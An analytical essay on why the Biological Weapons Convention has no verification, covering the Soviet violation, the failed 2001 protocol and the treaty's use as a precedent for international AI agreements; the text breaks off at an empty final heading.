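# The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification as an analogy for AI treaties

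## What the Convention bans, how the Soviet Union broke it, and what states report

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of weapons based on bacteria, viruses and toxins. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 190 states parties (countries legally bound by the treaty) after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. The Convention has no inspectors, and its parties have never agreed on a way to check one another's compliance. The Soviet Union helped draft the Convention, signed it, and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for most of the next two decades.

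Writers on AI governance often cite the Convention, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Some see it as a warning about agreements that nobody can check, while others see it as proof that rival powers can renounce a dangerous technology outright. Both readings depend on what governments agreed to in 1972 and why they left out inspection.

### A ban that turns on purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and keep them. Under Article I of the Convention, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

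Under the Convention, whether a laboratory may keep a biological agent depends on its purpose. The treaty has no list of forbidden organisms and sets no quantity above which a stock becomes illegal. Biology is dual-use, meaning that the same materials, equipment and skills serve both peaceful and military ends. A laboratory can lawfully keep a lethal pathogen to develop a vaccine, but it would break the treaty by keeping the same culture for a weapon. The type and amount of material are evidence of purpose, since a stock far beyond any medical need is hard to justify as peaceful.

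Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody could have engineered in 1972, and governments have not had to amend it each time the science advanced. But it also means that outsiders must judge intentions. Gary Samore, who coordinated the American position in later verification talks from the Clinton White House, describes the difficulty in *Bioweapons research is banned by an international treaty but nobody is checking* (2021). Research on defences against biological weapons is legal, and it typically requires work with dangerous pathogens and sometimes with delivery systems. He writes that telling a defensive programme from an offensive one "often comes down to intent".

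Article I also does not mention research or use. An early British draft would have banned research aimed at producing weapons agents, but the final text's ban starts at development, and no agreed line separates research from development. The parties addressed use only in 1996, when they declared at a review conference (a meeting they hold roughly every five years) that Article I covers it too.

Other articles require each party to destroy its stocks or convert them to peaceful purposes, to enforce the ban at home, and not to help anyone else acquire such weapons.

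### What a suspicious state can do

Verification means gathering evidence and using it to judge whether a state is meeting its treaty obligations. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) divides this into giving parties more assurance that the others are complying and investigating promptly and impartially when one appears not to be. The Convention has no permanent system for doing either and relies instead on two short articles.

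Article V commits the parties to consult and cooperate over any problem, either directly or through international procedures within the United Nations framework. Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, a history of the negotiations, calls the provision vague. Later review conferences tried to make it more specific by setting out how a party could call a consultative meeting. Cuba called such a meeting in 1997 after accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, but the meeting could not settle the question.

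Under Article VI, a party that believes another has broken the treaty may complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct. No state invoked the article until 2022, when Russia alleged that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Council to set up a commission. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

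The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged uses of chemical or biological weapons under a mechanism that is separate from the Convention and that the Security Council endorsed in 1988. The mechanism covers only use, so the Secretary-General cannot invoke it to investigate a state that is secretly building a stockpile.

### Why the negotiators left inspection out

The Convention began with a British proposal in 1968 to separate biological weapons from chemical ones, which earlier disarmament talks had always treated together. Zanders suggests that verification was part of the reason. Governments regarded intrusive inspection as indispensable to chemical disarmament, but Moscow opposed it, so a treaty on biological weapons alone looked easier to get.

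The British documents do not support Samore's account of Britain's original proposal. He writes that it would have required countries to identify relevant facilities and accept on-site inspections by an international agency, and that Britain and the United States dropped these provisions to win Soviet support.

The working paper that Britain submitted in Geneva on 6 August 1968 suggested that a body of experts under UN auspices investigate an allegation once a party had presented a plausible case. Zanders reads this approach as resting on the premise that strict verification was impossible. The draft treaty of 10 July 1969, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reprint in full, also relied on investigating complaints. A state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could complain to the Secretary-General, who would investigate without waiting for the Security Council's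 permission. Any other complaint, including one about secret production, had to go through the Council. Fred Mulley, the minister in charge, explained that a victim would open its territory to investigators, whereas an accused state might well refuse. The draft did not require states to declare facilities or accept routine visits, and it created no agency to carry out such visits.

On 24 October 1969, a British official wrote to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who was pressing Washington to give up biological weapons, to answer the charge that the draft had a "fatal defect" (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1969). The official wrote that Britain did not claim to be offering a verification system, and that its original paper had made clear that it thought one impossible and preferred an unverified ban to no ban.

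The letter also explains why Britain thought such a treaty worth having. Nobody could check that no one anywhere was doing anything illegal, but checking a specific charge against specific people at a specific place was a good deal easier. The official conceded that an inquiry into production might still achieve little, since the evidence could be gone before the investigators arrived. An inquiry into an actual attack was more likely to succeed, because the pattern of disease would itself be evidence. A government that expected to be exposed if it ever used these weapons would therefore have less reason to risk making them. The argument depends mostly on this last step, which is also its weakest. It assumes that a government wants the weapons for use and expects to be found out. The threat of exposure would do little to deter a government that wants a hidden reserve for a war in which exposure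 would no longer matter.

Washington was at first hostile to a treaty without verification. American officials told London in 1968 that they would feel obliged to attack any such proposal, so Britain presented a discussion paper that year and held back its draft. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons. SIPRI's *The Prevention of CBW* (1971) describes the step as unilateral, since it followed an internal policy review and did not depend on anything the Soviet Union did. The old objection was now much weaker, because the United States had already decided to give up its arsenal and would lose little by joining an unverified treaty that might bind others. Having nuclear weapons also made biological weapons easier to give up. The British official had told Meselson that the superpowers had far more effective ways of destroying each other, and that his real worry was smaller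 states looking for a "poor man's bomb".

The Soviet Union and its allies insisted on a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons until the spring of 1971, when they proposed a draft on biological weapons alone. Zanders notes that the draft contained no explicit ban on use, and so no procedure for investigating use. When negotiators merged the rival texts, they dropped Britain's provision for an automatic inquiry by the Secretary-General. According to Hansard (1971), the record of the British Parliament, the MP Greville Janner asked in November 1971 whether the government would try to restore it. The final treaty does not include the provision.

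Samore is therefore right that the Western powers accepted a weaker text to bring Moscow in. They gave up a way of establishing facts after an alleged attack, but a routine inspection regime had never been on offer. Before the Soviet Union had a chance to refuse one, Britain had concluded that no such regime would work.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before 1972, and it expanded the effort after signing the Convention. In 1973 and 1974 the leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise, which operated alongside the army's existing laboratories. Ken Alibek, later Biopreparat's second-in-command, estimated that some 60,000 people worked on the whole programme at its height in the late 1980s, about half of them in Biopreparat. The programme turned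 several of the most dangerous known pathogens into weapons and produced them on an industrial scale.

Alibek also recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans were cheating too. This belief may have had little influence on decisions at the top, since it was also a convenient excuse, but the treaty gave Moscow no way to test it. Without verification, a state that complies with an agreement cannot prove it, which may do as much damage as letting violators hide.

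The first public sign of trouble came in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet authorities blamed black-market meat from infected animals. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and in 1980 the United States raised the matter with Moscow, as Article V envisages. Moscow repeated its explanation. Soviet doctors presented the same account to American audiences as late as 1988, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible.

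Investigators settled the question only after the Soviet Union ended. The security service had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes, which indicated that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than eaten them. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city. The researchers plotted where the victims had been on a single day in early April. Most had been within a narrow band running downwind from the military compound, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. The team published the result in *Science* in 1994. The pattern of disease was fairly conclusive, as the Foreign Office had predicted to Meselson a quarter of a century earlier, but only once investigators could get into the city.

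By then insiders had exposed the programme itself. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had supposed. The British and American governments raised his account privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything and kept some rooms closed. Alibek, one of those hosts, left for the United States in 1992. He had held a higher position than Pasechnik and gave a fuller account.

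Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, ordered it to end, and conceded that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Samore notes that doubts remain about whether his order was fully carried out. In September 1992, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to its sites, but the arrangement lapsed within a few years, and foreign inspectors never entered the main military laboratories.

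The Convention's own procedures did almost nothing to expose the Soviet program. The Soviet Union gave a false explanation under Article V, and it would have vetoed a complaint under Article VI. The program was exposed because two men defected and the regime changed, and a treaty cannot arrange either.

South Africa, bound by the Convention from 1975, also broke it. Its programme was smaller than the Soviet Union's, was aimed largely at assassination, and came to light during the transition to majority rule. UN inspectors uncovered an Iraqi biological arsenal after the 1991 Gulf War. Samore counts Iraq's programme as a violation too, but Iraq had only signed the treaty when it was building those weapons and ratified it after its defeat.

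### The yearly reports

In 1986, with Sverdlovsk still unexplained, the states parties agreed to report to each other every year on activities that might otherwise arouse suspicion. These reports, called confidence-building measures, began in 1987. In 1991, after the Gulf War and the first private revelations about Biopreparat, the states added several subjects, including the two most sensitive, current biodefence programmes and past weapons programmes.

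| Form | What it asks for | History |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest levels of containment | Agreed in 1986 |
| A, part 2 | National biodefence programmes and their facilities | Added in 1991 |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Agreed in 1986 |
| C | Policy on publishing relevant research | Agreed in 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists | Agreed in 1986, dropped in 2011 |
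| E | Laws and regulations that implement the Convention | Added in 1991 |
| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | Added in 1991 |
| G | Facilities that produce human vaccines | Added in 1991 |

UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime*, which Filippa Lentzos wrote in 2019 for the UN's disarmament research institute, sorts compliance into legally binding, politically binding and wholly voluntary layers, with verification as a fourth, "elusive" layer. Diplomats usually place states' reports under the Convention in the politically binding layer. Governments have promised one another to submit them, but the treaty does not require it and nothing happens to a state that sends none.

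Many parties do not send reports. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) gives figures from the Convention's support unit, which counted 189 parties at the time. Since 2020, 136 of them had reported at least once, but only 60 had reported every year. The other 53 had sent nothing in that period, including 35 that had never reported since the exchange began. Each government decides whether to publish its report or share it only with other parties, and only a minority publish.

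Nobody checks whether the reports are accurate or complete. The Implementation Support Unit, which the parties created in 2006, collects and circulates them but has no mandate to judge them. It would struggle to do so anyway with its small staff, which Revill and colleagues put at three people in 2022. The review conference at the end of that year agreed to add a fourth. A government that doubts another's report can ask questions through consultation under Article V.

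States had been exchanging reports for eight years when negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995, and states kept exchanging them after those talks collapsed in 2001. The reports are now the parties' main source of official information about one another. A working group has been discussing how to strengthen the treaty.

Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps in reporting more to a shortage of staff and administrative continuity than to political resistance. That seems right for small states with little biotechnology, and better software or a fifth official in Geneva might help. But full participation would not by itself reveal a violator. The Soviet Union submitted reports from 1987 onwards, while Biopreparat was operating.

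## Whether biological compliance can be verified, and why the 2001 protocol failed

The states parties discussed the Convention's lack of inspections in September 1991, at the same review conference that expanded the yearly reports. Some governments wanted to start negotiating a verification agreement at once. Ward, a former American negotiator, writes in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the United States blocked this because it thought verifying the Convention was extremely difficult at best and that no international body could do it. The parties settled for a technical study.

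### What the experts found

The study group, VEREX (short for "verification experts"), met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat. Its members listed 21 possible measures. Governments could apply some from a distance, for example by reading a country's scientific publications, tracking its trade in equipment or photographing sites from satellites. Others required people on site to interview staff, audit records, take samples or watch a plant continuously. The experts asked how much each measure would reveal, whether governments could use it to distinguish permitted from prohibited work, how much it would cost, and what trade secrets could be lost.

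The experts agreed in VEREX (1993) that no single measure could establish whether a state was breaking the Convention. A sample can identify a bacterium but not its intended use. They were more hopeful about combining measures and worked through five examples. In one, a state declares its facilities, other governments compare the declaration with satellite images and shared information, and inspectors then visit the site. A false declaration gives the inspectors a specific claim to disprove. But the experts warned that combining measures could also compound their weaknesses.

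The experts concluded that, from a technical standpoint, some of the measures would strengthen the Convention. Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive, and they were certainly modest. The experts had shown that inspectors could learn useful things, but they left open how likely inspectors would have to be to catch a violator, and much of the 2001 dispute was about that question.

### From the study to a draft protocol

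In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement. The Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but thought that greater openness might still deter violations. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the group's mandate, which required compliance measures to cover "all relevant facilities and activities" while remaining cost-effective and unintrusive. These aims conflict if very many facilities are relevant.

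The mandate also reflected what different governments wanted from the talks. Western states cared most about compliance measures. Russia insisted on definitions of the Convention's terms. Developing countries insisted on Article X, in which the parties promise to share biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The group decided by consensus, so any participant could block a decision.

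Negotiations began in 1995, and from 1997 the delegates worked on a shared text with disputed wording in square brackets. Revill and colleagues note that the last version still had more than 1,000 pairs of brackets. On 30 March 2001 Tóth, who also chaired these negotiations, proposed a 218-page compromise, known as the draft protocol or composite text.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, compared what the draft offered with what the Convention provided alone. The main differences were these:

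| Part | Under the draft protocol | Under the Convention alone, in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Compulsory, covering the most relevant sites, such as larger biodefence facilities, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants | Yearly reports, which many states did not send |
| Random visits | At most seven a year in any one country, to declared sites | None |
| Clarification | Written questions, then a meeting, then if necessary a visit | Consultation under Article V |
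| Challenge investigations | At a suspect facility, or in the field after a suspected attack or a suspicious outbreak | Complaint to the Security Council, or a UN inquiry into alleged use |
| Standing organisation | A conference of the parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat | None |

Random visits were much lighter than an arms inspection. Up to four people would spend no more than two days at a site. They could not take samples, and the host government would control what they saw. Their main job was to judge whether a plant's equipment and capacity made sense for its stated purpose. In *Allergic Reaction*, a summer 2001 defence of the draft, Rosenberg writes that UN inspectors in Iraq had been good at spotting such mismatches but found it harder to get proof.

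### The American objections

On 25 July 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft "even with changes". USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) reproduces his speech in full.

Mahley's central argument was that no complete and accurate list of the sites relevant to the Convention was possible. He said that in the United States alone they numbered "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands", and that the total and the locations changed often. Almost any facility doing biological work on a meaningful scale could, under some conditions, switch to weapons work.

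Mahley also thought the negotiators had copied the wrong treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has declarations, inspections and a permanent inspectorate. Mahley argued that this works because the ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, and because economics confines their production to a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Inspectors can list those plants and visit them regularly, and any unlisted plant they find is suspicious. An undeclared biological laboratory would not stand out in the same way, because there would be thousands of them.

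He believed tougher inspections would not help. Washington had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. This is his most sweeping claim, since it would rule out any amended version of the draft, but he gave no evidence for it in the speech.

The remaining objections mainly concerned what declarations and visits might reveal. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so it had the most to lose from disclosure. Requiring states to declare everything would expose sensitive work on defences, but letting them omit some sites would give a violator somewhere to hide. Companies faced a similar risk, because a plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market and its equipment layout can reveal how it keeps costs down. A company that used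 its right to withhold such details might look guilty. Mahley added that the Senate was unlikely to approve the text, and he accused some delegations of trying to use the talks to weaken export controls.

### How much random visits could catch

Mahley described the visits as "twice-removed randomness", since inspectors would see a sample of the declared sites, which were themselves only a sample of the relevant ones. Some made-up figures show the force of this. Suppose that a country has 10,000 sites capable of weapons work, that it declares 500 of them, and that inspectors visit 50 of those each year. An illicit programme placed at random has a 1 in 20 chance of being at a declared site, and each declared site has a 1 in 10 chance of a visit. The chance that inspectors visit the programme in a given year is therefore

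1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200.

Over ten years the chance rises only to about 3 per cent, because random visits never reach a programme at an undeclared site. This estimate also assumes 50 visits, but the draft allowed only seven, which lowers the yearly chance to about 1 in 1,400. Inspectors who do reach the right site may still find nothing.

This calculation is weak because it treats the location of a weapons programme as random, when a government chooses where to hide one. Pearson and colleagues reply that the negotiators deliberately selected the most relevant sites and never tried to list every building with a fermenter. Surveys by several governments suggested that a typical European country would declare only tens of sites. In the made-up example, a programme at a declared site has a 1 in 10 chance of a visit each year and about a 65 per cent chance over ten years, while a programme anywhere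 else has no chance of one. The 1 in 200 figure averages these two risks, but a violator would prefer an undeclared site.

Random visits would mainly push illicit work away from declared sites. Rosenberg thinks this is worthwhile, and draws on an argument by Douglas MacEachin, formerly the CIA's deputy director for intelligence. A violator would prefer to use a working commercial plant as cover, since it can buy equipment and materials without attracting attention. If that plant might receive visitors, the violator would have to build a secret one, which would cost more and create more ways to be found out.

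Chemical inspections can also be sparse. Pearson and colleagues calculate that inspectors would have visited about 3.6 per cent of declared biological sites a year, assuming 2,500 such sites worldwide. For 2000, the chemical inspectorate planned to inspect 8 per cent of the sites in its third category of controlled chemicals and 0.1 per cent of ordinary organic chemical plants, but 70 per cent of the sites handling the most tightly controlled chemicals. Mahley was therefore right that chemical inspectors can concentrate on a small group of especially dangerous sites, and biology has no equally clear group.

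### Challenge investigations and undeclared sites

Random visits could not reach a site that a government had left off its list, but two other parts of the draft could. If a declaration seemed to omit a relevant site, other parties could use the clarification procedure, which might end in a visit. If they suspected a breach of the Convention, they could ask for a challenge investigation, whether the suspicion came from intelligence, a defector or an unusual outbreak of disease. The draft would therefore have made it risky to cheat at undeclared sites as well as declared ones. Mahley's sampling argument applies only to the random visits, not to challenge investigations, in which the accuser names the site.

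But the accuser has to know where to look. Ward points out that a few kilograms of agent could sicken or kill thousands of people, and that equipment in a single room might produce enough for a devastating attack. A state would not need a stockpile, because it could take over a legitimate plant and grow a starter culture into a large quantity within days. Intelligence agencies could easily miss a programme that small, since they underestimated even the vast Soviet one.

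An accused government could also refuse entry. Rosenberg argues that even a refusal would have been useful after the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, because Moscow would have had to defy the treaty openly, and the attention might have slowed its later build-up. This is plausible, though Moscow had already faced American accusations for years. Governments are also reluctant to make formal accusations. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first four years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

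### The case for accepting the draft

Pearson and colleagues think Mahley measured the draft against a standard that nobody had agreed to. The choice in 2001 was between the draft and the Convention as it stood, which had patchy reporting and no inspectors. Pearson and colleagues saw the protocol as one part of a "web of deterrence" that also included controls on dangerous pathogens, protection against attack, and the threat of sanctions or force. A government considering a weapons programme would have to weigh all of these together, so the protocol needed only to add to the government's doubts.

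The two sides used different tests. Rosenberg explains that Washington considered a treaty verifiable only if it could detect a violation, with high confidence, before the violation became a military threat. The draft plainly failed that test, and its supporters mostly did not claim otherwise. Mahley had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the Convention verifiable. It had wanted more openness, which could make cheating harder. He did not explain in July 2001 why this more modest aim was no longer worth pursuing.

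The critics also had good answers on confidentiality. American drug regulators made some 22,000 inspections a year, compared with at most seven visits under the protocol. Other governments had run about a dozen trial visits, half of them multinational or with foreign observers, and reported that hosts could protect their secrets. Mahley had said in the same testimony in 2000 that chemical inspections had not compromised sensitive information and that he expected to protect biological sites equally well. The trials are weaker evidence on whether visits could detect violations, since none of the hosts was hiding a weapons programme.

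American negotiators had also helped create the gaps that Mahley complained about. They had pressed for exemptions for smaller biodefence facilities, limits on which production plants states must declare, and a ban on sampling during visits. This makes his complaint look insincere, but the trade-off he described was real. A stricter text would have caught more violations but exposed more sensitive information, and the United States had consistently preferred to protect its own sites.

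### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

Ward blames the 1994 mandate for the protocol's failure. He was deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 to February 2001, so he knew the talks firsthand but also had an interest in defending his government. He left before Tóth released the draft and before the United States rejected it.

In Ward's account, several participants wanted a protocol that would have weakened the Convention. Russia proposed definitions and threshold quantities, with any stock below the threshold presumed legal. Ward suspected that Moscow wanted to protect continuing weapons work. He recalls that a Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty simply because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also proposed that challenge investigations disregard evidence from defectors, who had been the main source on the Soviet programme.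 Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks, such as the one at Sverdlovsk. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security.

Negotiators also fought over export controls. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a push for an expert panel that could overrule a government's refusal to export biological equipment. They also sought to abolish the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among mostly Western states to coordinate export controls. With such a panel, a government that suspected a buyer of making weapons might have had to reveal secret intelligence to justify its refusal. Tóth left most of these demands out of the draft. On 4 May 2001, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called for a return to the old bracketed text. Ward concludes that the talks were heading for a "train wreck" whatever the United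 States did.

This is hard to reconcile with what delegates said in July. In the two days before Mahley spoke, delegates speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported the draft as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson and colleagues. In *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Whitehair and Brugger cite an official in Geneva who said that the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the protocol. If those accounts are right, most of the seven signatories of the May statement had come to support the draft within three months, at least in public.

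Both accounts could be largely true. A state could support the draft as a basis for decision and still use the consensus rule to hold out for changes. Press reports had said since April that Washington would reject the text, so governments that disliked it could praise it at little risk. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the talks for Australia and New Zealand, judge that the group was still some way from agreeing on a robust regime. That supports Ward's view that the draft was in trouble, but not his claim that failure was inevitable. The American rejection ended the talks before the other governments had to show what they would accept.

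The accounts also conflict over whether the American objections were new. Mahley said that his delegation had raised them since 1995. Pearson and colleagues counted only 16 American working papers out of more than 450, found none that set out these objections, and noted that in 1998 the United States had joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. Revill and colleagues side with Mahley, writing that the concerns surprised few delegations and that other major powers partly shared them. Ward's description of a divided Washington may explain the discrepancy. American officials argued until 2000 over whether to follow the chemical model, and a delegation with conflicting instructions could easily object in meetings without submitting a full written alternative.

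Former officials also disagree about what another president would have done. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

### The position in December 2026

The Ad Hoc Group broke up in August 2001 without even a report, because delegates could not agree whether to blame the United States. That December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that no other country agreed and that the parties suspended the meeting for almost a year.

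Technical changes have since made verification easier in some ways and harder in others. Revill and colleagues note that commercial satellites in the early 1990s could not make out objects smaller than 5 to 10 metres across, and that hundreds of commercial satellites now orbit the Earth. Analysts can also search publications and trade records online. But manufacturers have adopted disposable bioreactors, which let a plant switch quickly from one product to another, so a visitor learns less from the equipment in place that day.

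In 2022 the parties created a working group to strengthen the Convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how the old disputes returned in February 2026. When delegates discussed a reference to "possible legally-binding measures", some objected to the word "possible", arguing that verification cannot work unless it binds everyone. Others wanted to explore voluntary measures alongside a binding core. The United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy stocks. Many delegations resisted, including some that still wanted to include Article X's promises on trade and cooperation.

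In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by pioneering an AI verification system. He did not explain what it would monitor or who would run it. AI could plausibly help with the off-site measures that VEREX listed by searching publications, shipping records and satellite images for inconsistencies. It could then point investigators towards undeclared sites, which random visits would not reach. But software cannot give inspectors access to laboratories, and, like a human analyst, it would struggle to tell a defensive programme from an offensive one. States would also have to trust whoever trained the system and chose its data.

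The working group's tenth session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. In August, delegates still had much to do to meet their December deadline, according to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They must adopt their report by consensus and send it to a review conference in 2027. On verification, they broadly agree that the conference should set up another working group.

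## The Convention as a warning and as a model for AI agreements

Writers on AI who cite the Convention mostly agree about its history. Some treat it as a warning and expect states to cheat on an AI treaty that has no inspectors, as the Soviet Union cheated on the Convention. Others treat it as a model and worry instead that the United States and China are too hostile to sign anything.

### The case for a warning

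*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) makes this case by comparing five international arrangements for such technologies. For each, it examines the purpose, the powers, who makes the decisions, and what happened when a member appeared to break the rules.

| Arrangement | Means of checking | Case of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspections, with reports to the Security Council | Iran's secret nuclear work, public from 2002 |
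| START treaties on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia's refusal of inspections from 2022 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Routine and challenge inspections | Syria's use of chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | Exchange of information only | Russia's blocking of updates to the control lists |
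| Biological Weapons Convention | Yearly reports and consultation | The Soviet programme |

They conclude that verification is "essential". In their account, inspection powers did much to make the nuclear and chemical bodies effective, while the Convention relied on what states chose to report and so failed to detect the Soviet programme. They expect AI agreements to need verification too, because of the technology's potential strategic value. Governments can rely less on a rival's word when the rival has more to gain by cheating. Their suggestions include on-site inspections, access to code and data centres, and hardware that alerts an international authority when it detects unauthorised code. They accept that these measures would expose secrets, and expect governments to tolerate intrusion roughly in proportion to how dangerous they think AI is.

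*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws the same lesson for military AI. It traces the Convention's verification problems to the mix of governments and private companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the dual-use nature of biology. It predicts that military AI will be even harder to verify, and that agreements without credible verification may bring "limited security benefits". The Convention is not unusual. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, which they describe as a political choice that is fragile.

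Wasil and colleagues mistakenly write that the United States rejected VEREX's proposed protocol in 2001. The United States rejected Tóth's draft protocol, and VEREX had only assessed possible measures. The mistake makes it look as though a government rejected the experts' own design.

More seriously, the comparison cannot show that inspected treaties are violated less often. Wasil and colleagues looked for a case of non-compliance under each of the five arrangements and found one for each. They also treat challenge inspections as crucial to the success of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that none has ever taken place. The possibility of one may still deter some governments, though the effect probably weakens with each decade in which nobody requests one.

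### The case for a model

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", uses or behaviours of AI that nobody may permit under any circumstances. The organisers' examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign.

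The organisers cite the Convention to answer the charge that such an agreement is impossible. They date both it and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to "the height of the Cold War", and take them as proof that hostile governments can cooperate. A single good example is enough to support this claim, because it is about what can happen. The Convention is also closer to a red line than most arms treaties are, because it bans a whole category of weapon instead of limiting numbers, and it covers weapons that nobody had yet invented.

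When the organisers presented the call on an online forum, a reader objected to this example, quoting an essay on the treaty's history. According to the essay, President Nixon privately called the Convention a "jackass treaty" and relied on nuclear retaliation to deter a biological attack, while the Soviet Union expanded its secret work as soon as it had signed. One of the organisers replied that they knew about this difficulty and that the call mentions verification and enforcement because of it. The organiser thought an inspectorate for AI companies modelled on the IAEA would already help a great deal, and offered to see whether the campaign could add a caveat.

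By July 2026 the campaign's website listed more precedents. It kept the sentence about the Biological Weapons Convention and added one saying that the Chemical Weapons Convention "went further" by creating a body that has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. This is an improvement, but the website still did not mention that anyone had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

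The organiser's reply fairly describes the treaty the campaign wants, which would include a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent oversight body. That makes the Convention an awkward precedent, because governments were able to agree on it partly by leaving out inspection. It also required little of the United States, which had already renounced biological weapons, and the Soviet Union did not give up its own. Calling 1972 "the height of the Cold War" is also an exaggeration, since the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences that year.

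The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 would be a better example for the campaign. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, yet they accepted on-site inspections as well as a ban, and the United States set up an agency in 1988 to carry out its inspections. However, the treaty covered missiles, which are much easier to count than pathogens.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The call is for an agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign's suggested next steps are more modest. By that date, states could propose a General Assembly resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing governments could launch treaty negotiations through a joint ministerial statement.

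Governments came closest to the second route on 22 September 2026, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. This falls well short of negotiating a treaty, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. The next day, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

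There was little more progress in November. A UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). That same week, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, or by late 2027.

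The deadline will therefore almost certainly pass without an agreement. This is weak evidence about whether red lines are achievable, because the campaign allowed only about fifteen months. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in August 1968, and the Convention opened for signature nearly four years later, even though the United States had unilaterally renounced the weapons in between.

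### How states leave

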